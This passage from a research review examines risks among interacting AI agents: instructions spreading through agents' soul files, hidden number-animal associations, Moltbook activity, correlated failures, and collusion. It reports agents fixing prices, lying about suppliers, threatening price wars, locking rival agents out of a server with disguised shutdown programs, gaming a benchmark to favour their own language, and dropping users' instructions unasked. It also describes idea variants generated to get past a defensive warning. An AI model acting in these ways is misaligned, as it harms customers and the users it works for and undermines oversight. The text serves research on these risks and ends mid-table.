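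In their second experiment, the researchers tested whether an idea could pass along a chain of agents. An agent carrying the idea met a fresh agent, and each had ten turns to exchange messages and edit its own files. If the fresh agent adopted the idea, the researchers wiped its context, leaving only its files, and introduced it to the next agent. These files included a memory file and a "soul file", whose text the software inserted into the agent's instructions every time it started. Before this experiment, an AI model had rewritten the ideas over several generations, and the researchers had kept the versions that spread best.

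Wiping an agent's context removed anything it had not saved. How often a saved instruction spread depended largely on where the agent had saved it. In tests with instructions to carry out some action, agents that had saved the instruction in the soul file got the next agent to adopt it in 55 percent of meetings. The rate was 17 percent for agents that had saved it in another file, mostly because they never mentioned it.

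Agents also reinterpret what they receive. One chain began with a call for AI rights, but late in the chain only the custom of treating the next agent as a real mind remained. Another began with American technological dominance and ended with agents noting their dependence on a common type of processor and operating system. These ideas kept spreading about as well as before, even as their original content disappeared. Counting adopters would therefore overstate how far the original belief had spread, and a filter for its wording would miss the later versions. Ideas changed less when they came with an order to copy the text exactly.

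Finally, agents can refuse to adopt a belief or instruction. In the coding teams, the belief that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running on GPT-5.4 or two Claude models. Even in the Gemini teams, truly harmful actions were rare. Harmless beliefs spread among agents running on more of the models. One of the Claude models, Sonnet 4.6, was also immune in the chain. Even when the researchers had written the instruction into its own soul file, it rejected the instruction, deleted it, and warned the other agent. Capability alone does not explain the differences, since GPT-5.4 was about as easy to convert in the chain as the much smaller Haiku 4.5.

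The simplest defence was a short paragraph in the agent's instructions, warning that some ideas promote their own spread and telling the agent not to comply with requests to do something and pass it on. This completely stopped the spread of the action instructions. The researchers then generated more than 150 new versions designed to get past the warning in Haiku 4.5, and none spread beyond a single agent. Some warned agents even persuaded the carrier to clean up its soul file.

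Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited, and their evidence supports this for ideas that include an open request to spread them. The chain was, if anything, a favourable setting for such ideas, because most agents started with nothing to do except talk to the agent in front of them. When the researchers gave them coding tasks, the work often distracted carriers from passing the idea on. In a mock social network, the same method produced no idea that spread by persuasion alone, partly because unrelated posts diluted the message.

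The warning may be less effective against ideas that spread without a request to pass them on. If an agent posts a wrong reading of its task, the post contains no such request for a warned agent to recognise, and other agents may adopt the reading simply because it looks useful. Papadopoulos and colleagues did not test ideas that arise on their own while a group of agents works together. Anderson suggests that their result may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate the kinds of ideas that would spread in practice.

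### Hidden associations

An agent also cannot refuse something it does not notice. Language models connect some numbers with unrelated ideas, for reasons researchers do not fully understand, and Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) used these connections in *Thought Virus*. For example, instructing the small model Qwen2.5-7B to favour 613 makes it more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. The team found such pairs by trying every number from 000 to 999.

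Researchers arranged six copies of a model in a chain and told the first to love a certain number and spread that love. After the conversation, they asked each agent for its favourite animal. They threw out the few conversations in which an agent had mentioned the animal being tested for. As a control, they also ran conversations about random numbers, because talking about any number could change the agents' answers.

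On average, numbers linked to lions made the first agent name the lion 20 times as often as random numbers did. The bias weakened as it moved down the chain, with the ratio falling to about 6 for the second agent and 2 for the last. Among the ten animals tested, the difference was statistically significant for nearly all in the first three agents, but for only three in the sixth. Weckbecker and colleagues expect networks built around a central agent to be more vulnerable, presumably because every member is close to the source, but they tested only chains.

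The effect on honesty was much smaller. The researchers tested chains of three agents with numbers that made the model either more or less accurate on questions about common misconceptions. The average accuracy gap between the two kinds of number was 1 percentage point for the first agent and 0.4 points for the third. Discussing numbers at all lowered accuracy more than the hidden associations did. The third agent scored about 74 percent with either kind, while the model scored 78.7 percent under ordinary instructions with no such conversation. The version of *Thought Virus* published at the machine learning conference ICML replaced "viral misalignment" in its subtitle with "spreading subliminal biases", which fits these results better.

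The associations also differ between models, so a number that suggests lions to one agent may suggest nothing to an agent running on another model. But the messages that carry them are hard to filter because they contain nothing objectionable. The same problem affects training data. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), models trained on another model's paraphrases picked up its preference for an animal. The preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18 when it contradicted the preference. So far, the evidence comes only from cases where both models were the same. Checking which model wrote a text may therefore be a better safeguard than checking its content.

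### How much of Moltbook people directed

Ideas seemed to spread among agents on a huge scale on Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit. Its agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that prompts each agent every few hours to read and post. More than 150,000 agents registered in the first three days, and they were soon debating their own consciousness, publishing manifestos against humanity and promoting a religion called Crustafarianism. Meta bought the site in March, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

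People were behind much of this activity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) estimates how much from the timing of posts. The software activates each agent on a schedule, so an agent left alone posts at fairly regular intervals. When its owner tells it to post, the intervals become less regular. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 percent posted regularly enough to look autonomous and 54.8 percent irregularly enough to suggest human involvement. The rest fell in between.

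Li also traced six themes that had made headlines, including consciousness, the religion and the manifestos, back to their earliest posts. None started with a clearly autonomous account. One, the agents' habit of writing about "my human", came from the platform's suggestions for what to post. Four accounts produced 32 percent of all comments, almost all on a single day and with timing that suggests automated scripts. The site's claimed 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 people.

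Timing is indirect evidence, and an agent can post irregularly for other reasons, such as an unreliable computer. Li's main check was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Accounts with irregular timing dominated the first six hours after the restart, as expected if their owners were paying closer attention. But elsewhere Li reports a high share of regular accounts in the days after the restart and says these agents needed no reconnecting and came back first. The two explanations conflict, so the percentages are best read as rough estimates. The conclusion that people started most of the famous themes is better supported because it also rests on the earliest posts and on the sharp decline of several themes after the shutdown.

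### Whether Moltbook posts changed other agents

Yee and Koh counted 10,323 cascades on Moltbook, in which a phrase appeared in one agent's post and then in other agents' posts. Most were small, but a few were enormous. The shared phrase could be as short as two words, so some cascades may be coincidence. Others may be the work of one person with many accounts.

Yee and Koh's results on repeated exposure are also hard to interpret. In one of their statistical models, an agent is more likely to adopt a phrase the more often it sees the phrase, with diminishing returns. In the other, each further exposure is associated with a 47 percent lower rate of adoption. Neither result is good evidence against the effect of a second voice in *Agents Catching Agents*, because ten posts from one source are not the same as agreement between two sources.

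A better test is whether an agent behaves differently after an encounter. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on someone else's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. On average, the later posts were no closer in meaning to the post it had commented on, and the results looked much the same for random posts from the same day. Agents also did not visibly move towards the kind of post that had earned them the most upvotes or away from the kind that had earned the fewest.

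*MoltNet* (2026) found more influence between agents. Agents posted more often after receiving many upvotes, and hostile posts early in a thread led to more conflict in the replies. The differing findings can both be right. An agent replying in a thread has the hostile post in its context, so the post can affect the reply. By the time the agent starts a new post elsewhere, the hostile post may no longer be in its context. Upvotes could likewise affect how much an agent posts without changing what it writes about.

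Papadopoulos and colleagues searched Moltbook for ideas that had spread from agent to agent. They started with 1.4 million posts, removed a large spam campaign, and narrowed the rest to about 2,000 that seemed to ask other agents to pass something on. In the clearest case, posts asked agents to write in a particular forum and to repeat the request in everything they posted. Seven accounts with nearly synchronised timing wrote most of these posts. Some other agents complied, but the activity ended soon after the seven accounts stopped. The request did not spread beyond the first agents who picked it up, which is consistent with a reproduction number below 1. Crustafarianism lasted a little longer after its main promoter slowed down, possibly because people had become interested in it.

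Groups of agents can grow more distinctive without their members influencing one another. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied 42 topical forums on Moltbook over 100 days. The forums' vocabularies drifted apart, and in many of the smaller, specialised forums the posts became more alike. But agents that stayed in a forum for a long time did not change how they wrote. Newcomers tended to join forums whose posts already resembled their own, and agents that fitted in stayed active longer. Suppose a forum has 50 agents that write about markets and 50 that write about poetry. If 40 of the poets leave and 40 more market writers join, the share writing about markets rises from 50 to 90 percent, even though no agent has persuaded another.

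## Why agents built on the same model fail together

Agents can also behave alike without any contact, because they are copies of the same model. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several parts fail together for a shared reason, rather than because one brought down the others. For example, a flood can disable all the backup pumps in a basement. For AI agents, the shared cause can be the model, the instructions or something in the environment.

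### Identical choices

A language model gives each possible next piece of text a probability, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two copies of the model with the same context produce the same probabilities. If one option has a very high probability, most copies will pick it, however many alternatives exist.

Anthropic published several examples in August 2026. When a group of agents came online at the same time to build a computer game, 18 out of 30 created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) called "mvp-game-loop". Agents that couldn't see one another's choices would produce this result on average if each had a 60 percent chance of picking that name. In a writing workshop where agents could choose any subject, several agents across more than one run called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another group told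 to make something impressive, most agents built one of two kinds of program. Although these agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects still ran into similar problems.

Agents that give their stories the same title do no harm, but identical decisions are more damaging when agents compete for something limited. As with the restaurant bookings, a tactic that works for one agent fails when all of them use it. Anthropic had agents manage jobs for a system with a fixed capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote background programs that requested admission for their jobs 30 times a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests.

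Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, since they will have different histories and won't all run on the same model. But it still expects agents facing the same situation to act much more alike than people would.

### What correlation does to the number of failures

Let $p$ be the chance that one agent fails in a given round. The correlation $r$ measures how strongly the failures of two agents go together. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) defines it as

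$$r=\frac{P(\text{both fail})-p^2}{p(1-p)}$$

The correlation $r$ between two agents' failures is 0 when the failures are unrelated and 1 when the agents always fail together. If each agent fails in 1 percent of rounds ($p = 0.01$) and $r$ is 0.5, an agent fails in about half of the rounds in which a particular other agent fails.

For $N$ agents, the variance of the share that fails is

$$\text{Var}=p(1-p)\left[r+\frac{1-r}{N}\right]$$

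If 1,000 agents each have a 1 percent chance of failing, the expected number of failures is ten, whatever the correlation $r$ between failures. With $r=0$, the variance of the fraction that fails is $0.0099/1000$, so the standard deviation is 0.3 percent of the group, or about 3 agents. With $r=0.5$, the variance is $0.0099\times0.5005$ and the standard deviation is 7 percent, or about 70 agents.

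A standard deviation of 70 around an average of ten means that most rounds have few failures and a few rounds have very many. In the simplest case, the agents all fail or all succeed together in half of the rounds and fail independently in the other half. Out of 200 rounds, about 99 then have no failures, 100 have about ten each, and in one round all 1,000 agents fail. If the agents always failed independently, more than 25 would fail in fewer than one in 50,000 rounds.

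A developer who tests one agent on 10,000 separate tasks will measure 99 percent reliability in both cases. The average is correct, but it doesn't show whether all the agents could fail in the same round. To estimate $r$, the developer has to put many agents in the same situation and count how many fail at once.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows that adding agents to a majority vote can't reduce the variance below $p(1-p)r$, because only the $(1-r)/N$ term shrinks as $N$ grows. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) expresses the same limit as an effective group size, $N/[1+(N-1)r]$. A thousand agents with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about two independent ones. The paper reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 among repeated answers from one model, so even an unlimited number of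 copies would be equivalent to fewer than two independent agents.

Adding more copies to a vote therefore soon stops improving its accuracy. Suppose each copy of a model is right 90 percent of the time on four fifths of the questions. On the remaining fifth, each copy gives the same wrong answer 70 percent of the time and the right answer otherwise. One copy is then right on 78 percent of all questions, and a majority vote among hundreds of copies is right on 80 percent, because voting corrects occasional errors but not those that most copies share.

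*The Six Sigma Agent* underestimates the effect of correlated errors. It concludes that a group of 11 agents, each wrong 5 percent of the time, can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99 and still meet a target of 3.4 errors per million decisions. By the paper's own formula for correlated agents, however, the group's error rate at that correlation could be nearly 5 percent, about the same as a single agent's. Even a correlation of 0.01 could produce about 500 errors per million.

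### Feedback loops

The agents at the job queue made their own queue longer. This kind of feedback loop arises when agents react to a signal that their own actions have changed, and it can be worse when they all react the same way.

Suppose 100 funds own the same share, and each fund that sells lowers the price by 0.1 percentage points. Each fund's agent sells once the price has fallen by a certain amount. If those amounts are spread evenly between 0 and 20 percent, bad news that lowers the price by 3 percent makes 15 funds sell. Their sales lower the price by another 1.5 percentage points, which makes seven or eight more sell, and so on until the price has fallen by about 6 percent. If every agent instead sells once the price has fallen by 3 percent, all 100 funds sell and the fall reaches 13 percent.

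But if news caused a fall of only 2 percent, the varied agents would deepen it to 4 percent, while the identical agents would do nothing. A market of identical agents can therefore look calmer than a varied one after small shocks, but fall much further after a large one.

Simple programs produced a feedback loop during the flash crash of 6 May 2010. US regulators later found that a large investor's program had sold futures contracts at a rate tied to recent trading volume. Fast trading programs passed the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the first program sold even faster. Share prices fell by several percent within minutes and then mostly recovered. The programs were quite different from one another, so the episode does not illustrate the added danger of identical agents.

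Financial authorities now worry about that danger. In April 2025, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in the financial system* pointed out that firms' collective behaviour can threaten stability even when each firm is well managed. According to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading*, the Bank expected firms with similar models and data to take similar positions, but thought more personalised strategies could reduce herding.

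In June 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in *Agents of change* (2026) that agents responding alike to the same triggers could amplify price swings in a crisis. She asked whether markets need something like a circuit breaker that stops trading when faulty models cause a crash. In November, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, described a similar risk from traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data, as EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports. He added that agents might move customers' deposits faster than banks can respond.

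These are warnings about what could happen. In an April letter to Parliament, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), Breeden wrote that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that endangers the whole system, though the risk could grow quickly. In her June speech, she added that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research.

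There is some evidence that the conditions for shared failure exist in financial markets. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) examined live trading calls from separate AI signals and found that they erred in the same direction, being too optimistic about prices. It also cites a study that found trading in hard-to-analyse companies became more one-sided after ChatGPT launched. Shared reliance on AI would explain this, but so might other market changes at the time. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are building a simulated market, with language models as portfolio managers, to study agents under controlled conditions. The aims of BIS's *Project Logos* include finding out what makes the agents act alike and whether they amplify stress.

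### Telling a common cause from spread

When many agents make the same mistake, it can look as if the mistake spread between them even if it didn't. Suppose two teams of 50 agents each have their own shared folder, and one folder contains an outdated manual. Forty agents in the team with that folder follow the manual and delete the wrong files, while none in the other team do. Because team members also exchange messages, every agent that failed has been in contact with others that failed, even though the mistake came from the manual and no message passed it on.

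Similar behaviour among neighbouring agents does not show that they copied one another, because agents in contact usually share other things too, such as a model, a task or a set of files. They may also be in contact because they were already alike. On Moltbook, for example, agents tended to join forums that already suited them. The order of failures can also mislead. If a shared manual causes the failures but the agents open it at different hours, they fail one after another, just as they would if each had copied the last.

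The surest way to tell whether agents fail from a common cause or because they influence each other is to run them separately with the same contexts, which is also the test for emergence. If they still fail at the same rate, the cause is common. Researchers can also let the agents communicate and change what one of them says, as Chataigner and colleagues did with their planted answers. If the other agents' behaviour changes, that agent is influencing them. After a real incident, investigators can check the logs for agents that failed before they had read anything from another agent, because spread cannot explain those failures. Identical prices set by competing sellers' agents could also come from either a common cause or influence, as could message channels that several agents invent in parallel.

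The right remedy depends on the answer. Filtering messages would not have helped the team with the outdated manual, but replacing the manual would have corrected 40 agents at once. A reproduction number calculated from those failures would be meaningless.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, shows how a common cause can look like influence. He tested whether AI models had influenced people on the forecasting site Metaculus, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The crowd's forecasts had moved towards those that AI models later gave. But both sets of forecasts also tended towards the actual outcomes, and once Spiro accounted for this, he could no longer distinguish the models' influence from zero. The study had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so some influence remains possible.

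Misbehaviour can also start from a common cause and then spread between agents. Anderson describes how something in a shared environment, such as an AI company's main code repository, could make many agents misbehave at once, and they might then encourage one another. This could happen even if no agent had a lasting bad goal or was waiting for a signal, so a safety argument based on showing that a model has no such goal would not rule it out.

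### Mixing models

Models from different companies also make the same mistakes, so using different models may not stop agents from failing together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked a wrong option at random. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies, so mixing models may become less useful as models improve.

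Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real CVs. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview. The figure would be 75 percent if every firm used the same model and 0.3 percent if the firms' rankings were unrelated. Mixing models therefore helped a great deal, but the models still tended to reject the same people. Some of those people were presumably unsuited to the job and rightly rejected.

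Spiro found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This estimate needs caution because the models are now old and the measure inflates the correlation. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Two forecasters who always answered close to 50 percent, with small unrelated variations, would have almost perfectly correlated errors because the same outcome is subtracted from both forecasts.

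The evidence is clearer in programming, because researchers can run the code and see where it fails. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Ron and colleagues in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested twelve models on 224 problems. Voting achieved less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and no combination of models beat the best single model. Changing the prompts barely affected how independent the failures were. The two voting results are compatible, because a vote can beat the average version without beating the best one.

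Mixing models also cannot supply something that every model lacks, so a vote among them cannot select an option that none of them proposed. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models often recommended different brands, but mostly failed in the same way, by never finding a brand at all.

In the example of 1,000 agents, halving the correlation from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers the standard deviation only from 70 agents to 50. Lowering the standard deviation to 10 would require a correlation below 0.01, far lower than any of these studies suggests is achievable. Mixing models does more to limit the worst case. Suppose half of the agents run on a second model whose shared failures are unrelated to those of the first. At least 500 agents then fail in one round out of 100 instead of one in 200, but all 1,000 fail in only about one in 40,000. Mixing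 is therefore worthwhile if the system can survive losing half its agents.

The same reasoning applies to an AI monitor that checks other agents' work. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. Anderson recommends monitors from a different model family than the agents they watch. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* adds that developers should remeasure the correlation whenever a model changes.

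Some of the variety can come from outside the models. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system in which 21 agents each use a different method. If they all share one model, they could still be making "a single hidden bet", so the paper suggests adding optimisation programs that do not depend on a language model. At the job queue, each agent could wait for a random time before asking again, as computers on a shared network have long done when their messages collide. This works even for identical agents, because a random number, not the model's judgement, sets the delay. But an agent that skips the wait gets its job in sooner, so the rule is hard to maintain among agents that work for different people.

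## Collusion and conflict between agents with separate goals

Agents that work for different people can fail by cooperating too much or too little. Pricing agents for rival shops may cooperate on prices instead of competing, which hurts customers. Agents with incompatible instructions may sabotage one another when asking their users would have resolved the conflict.

### Why repeated pricing can keep prices high

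Economists use the Bertrand game to study price competition. In each round, several sellers of the same product set their prices at the same time, and every customer buys from the cheapest. Suppose three sellers each pay $10 a unit, and 300 customers are willing to pay up to $14. If all three charge $14, each sells 100 units and earns $400. A seller that drops its price to $13.99 wins all 300 customers and earns almost $1,200. The other two have the same incentive to undercut, so in a game with only one round the price falls to about $10.

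In a repeated game, sellers can punish a price cut. Suppose all three charge $14 until one undercuts the others, after which they all charge $10 for good. Undercutting then earns about $1,200 once and nothing afterwards, while sticking to $14 earns $400 in every round. The better choice depends on how much a seller values later profits. Let $\delta$ be the value now of a dollar earned in the next round. If $n$ sellers share a total profit of $M$ per round, high prices hold when

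$$\frac{M}{n}\left(1+\delta+\delta^2+\dots\right)=\frac{M}{n(1-\delta)}\ge M,\quad\text{so}\quad \delta\ge 1-\frac{1}{n}$$

To sustain collusion, three sellers must each value the next round's profit at least 2/3 as much as the current round's. With eight sellers, the threshold rises to 7/8, because each gets only an eighth of the profit by cooperating but could take the whole market by undercutting. Agents that change their prices every hour can easily meet this condition, since a dollar in an hour is worth nearly as much as a dollar now.

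The calculation assumes that every seller sees a price cut immediately and that nobody knows which round is the last. Nobody can punish a cut made in a known final round, so sellers have no reason to keep prices high in that round, or in the one before it, and so on back to the first. The formula shows only that high prices can last, not how sellers would reach them without communicating.

### Language models as sellers

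*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether language models would collude on prices without being told to. Simpler learning programs had done so in earlier experiments, but only after long training. The researchers instructed two GPT-4 agents to maximise long-run profit and had them set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' prices, its own sales and profit, and its notes from the previous round. The agents could not send messages, and the researchers did not tell them how customers respond to prices or that their rival was also an AI.

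Prices settled above the competitive level, and the last few lines of the instructions affected how far above. When those lines included an instruction not to "take actions which undermine profitability", the pair earned almost as much as a monopolist that owned both firms would. When they instead included a hint that lower prices usually sell more, the agents set lower prices, though still above the competitive level. When the researchers asked agents without the hint, those agents also said that lower prices sell more, so the hint gave no new information.

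To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set a higher price than it had originally. This is good evidence that reasoning about price wars can raise prices, but only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars, so other causes probably matter too. The agents also tended to answer a rival's price cut with cuts of their own that faded over several rounds. This resembles the punishment in the theory but is much milder.

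The August 2026 version of the paper reports similar results with GPT-5.2, a far more capable model. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. With a cost of 1 per unit, the competitive price in this market is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.93. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76 percent of runs with the profit reminder and in 29 percent with the hint about lower prices. Prices almost never rose above the monopoly level.

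Sellers can also avoid competing by selling different products. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that chose how much of each of several products to sell ended up dividing the market between them.

In August 2026, Anthropic described a Bertrand game with three to eight agents, each of which paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

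Anthropic calls the silent matching collusion too, but identical prices alone do not prove it. Competing sellers with the same costs would also charge the same price, just above cost, and copies of one model might pick the same price without looking at the list. The test is how far the price stays above cost, but Anthropic's post does not give the prices. The agreed minimum prices are much clearer evidence of collusion, because the agents put their purpose in writing.

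A private channel had a similar effect in auctions. The forum post *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* reports that agents that could chat agreed on minimum prices and took turns at the profitable trades, although nothing in their instructions suggested it. Games scored high for illegality 75 percent of the time with Grok 4 and 32 percent of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.

### What competition law can reach

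Fish and colleagues use "algorithmic collusion" to mean that learning programs set prices above the competitive level without humans designing them to do so. The main ban on price fixing in both the United States and the European Union is narrower. It covers agreements and similar coordination between firms, and a high price alone does not break it. A petrol station that matches the price of the station across the road is generally within the law, even if customers at both stations pay more as a result.

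Sales managers who colluded on prices through a private channel would be in legal trouble. If agents did the same, a court would still have to decide whether their messages amount to an agreement between the firms that deployed them. Investigators could at least read those messages, whereas agents that only watch a public price list leave no such record.

Regulators could instead look at the instructions that firms give their agents. But the wording that brought profits close to monopoly level in the GPT-4 experiment is something any business might write in good faith. Firms that plead ignorance may still be held responsible. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

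Another approach is to make high prices less profitable. Garra added a warning to the agents' instructions, which lowered prices but did not remove the problem. Deducting expected damages from the agents' profits worked better and brought prices close to the competitive level. These damages grew with the overcharge, whereas a fixed fine costs a cartel the same whether it overcharges by 5 percent or 50. Adding another seller that set prices at random lowered prices even more. Garra could calculate the competitive price exactly, but a real authority would have to estimate it to work out the overcharge.

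None of these experiments shows that pricing agents are colluding in real markets. Fish and colleagues note that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace have adopted generative AI for pricing. They also cite research finding that firms that adopted any kind of AI pricing later raised their markups faster than other firms. Collusion could explain this, but so could better estimates of what each customer will pay.

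### Cartels and broken promises in Vending-Bench Arena

The best-known cartels among AI agents come from Vending-Bench, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs. An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email and sets prices, and its score is its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another.

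In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 competed in a simulation against agents running on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and an older Claude model, and organised what Inc. called a price cartel. The price of bottled water rose to $3. Futurism reports that the same agent also steered its competitors towards expensive suppliers and denied it simulated months later.

Anthropic later linked this kind of behaviour to training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, this training unintentionally contributed to dishonesty in the previous model, Opus 4.7, so Anthropic left it out of Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) confirms that the new model no longer lied or tried to control competitors.

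Opus 4.8 was also easier to cheat than Opus 4.7. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers and accepted prices about twice as high. At the highest reasoning setting, its average final balance was $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. At a lower setting the gap was much smaller, with $5,787 for Opus 4.8 and $7,971 for Opus 4.7. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning filled the newer model's context and made it forget more, so the training change probably accounts for only part of the drop.

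Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, after Anthropic removed the training, so Anderson's claim that the lying, cartels and threats disappeared goes too far. In one run, Opus 4.8 considered whether another agent might report it for collusion, decided that the simulation allowed price coordination, and raised its main drink prices by about 34 percent. It also threatened a price war against agents that broke the agreement. The training can't explain the whole pattern unless Opus 4.6 received it too, because Opus 4.6 was forming cartels before Opus 4.7 existed.

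Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports five Arena runs in which only Claude Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never accepted them. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap at least that wide would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally likely to form cartels.

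Fable 5 also called price fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered a pricing deal that could pass as "market stabilization". Despite its scheming, it finished behind both competitors.

Agents can form a cartel and then break it. In a July 2026 run, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 once the others had agreed. If 300 customers each bought one bottle at the lowest price, and split evenly between sellers when prices matched, keeping the agreement would earn each seller $65, while undercutting by a cent would earn $192 until the others responded. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 had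 the highest average balance, at $11,182. Opus 5 had also broken agreements, invented rival bids to put pressure on suppliers and ignored complaints that called for refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

The agents often recognised that they were in a simulation, and some used this to justify what they did, so they might be more careful with real customers. But Andon Labs noticed that when Opus 4.8 turned down a cartel, it usually seemed worried about a penalty, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused on ethical grounds. An agent that refuses only because it fears a penalty may collude when it expects nobody to check.

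### Three agents on one server

The vending agents knew they had competitors, but in another experiment the agents did not initially know that the others existed. Anthropic modelled this experiment on something it had seen in real use. It gave three copies of the same model conflicting tasks, with each told to rewrite the same program on a shared server in a different programming language. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model it tested.

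Only one version of the program could be in use, so each agent's progress undid another's. The agents quickly concluded that somebody was obstructing them on purpose. Their contexts didn't mention colleagues with different instructions, and the work of such a colleague would look much like sabotage. When an agent then protected its own version, it gave the other two more reason for suspicion.

The conflict escalated as agents locked one another out of the server and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work. Some disguised these programs as harmless tools or as another agent's work. The agents sometimes hesitated. One running on Claude Mythos Preview noted that cutting off the others' access could harm "real colleagues", but weighed this against the risk that the fight would never end and would leave the program unusable.

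Some episodes ended by force, when one agent shut the others out, or in passivity, when all but one gave up. Others ended in a truce, when the agents worked out that their instructions conflicted and agreed to stop. Agents that reached a truce often left written apologies, removed their hostile programs and asked for a human to decide. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98 percent of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

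The 98 percent figure measures only how the episodes ended. In some of the Mythos 5 episodes, one agent won by force before it restored the others' access and made peace. On a real server, an hour-long lockout could do damage that making peace afterwards would not repair. All three agents were also copies of the same model, which may have made it easier for them to settle on the same solution. A truce needs every agent's consent, so a single agent running on a less cooperative model could prevent one.

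Agents that agree to a truce may also fail the people they work for. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which programming language ran fastest. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions without those users being asked, though this was better than sabotage.

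### Hundreds of agents with selfish or cooperative instructions

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied large groups of agents that cannot communicate or tell who did what, much as when many users' assistants draw on one online service. Asking a model for every move would have been expensive, so they had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each write strategies in plain language and then turn them into code. The models wrote half of the strategies under cooperative instructions, such as to be altruistic, and half under selfish ones.

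In one of the three games, each player has one unit to keep or contribute. Contributions double and everyone shares them equally, so each player gets 2 units if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. But a player who contributes a unit gets only half a unit back in a group of four, and only about 0.03 in a group of 64. In another game, players share a resource that runs out if too many of them take too much, as in Fishbanks. In the third, the group avoids a disaster only if at least half of the players contribute to preventing it.

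Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and gave it either cooperative or selfish instructions. Users tended to copy others whose agents earned more. The table gives the group's total earnings after 2,000 rounds of copying, on a scale from the worst possible total (0 percent) to the best (100 percent).

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
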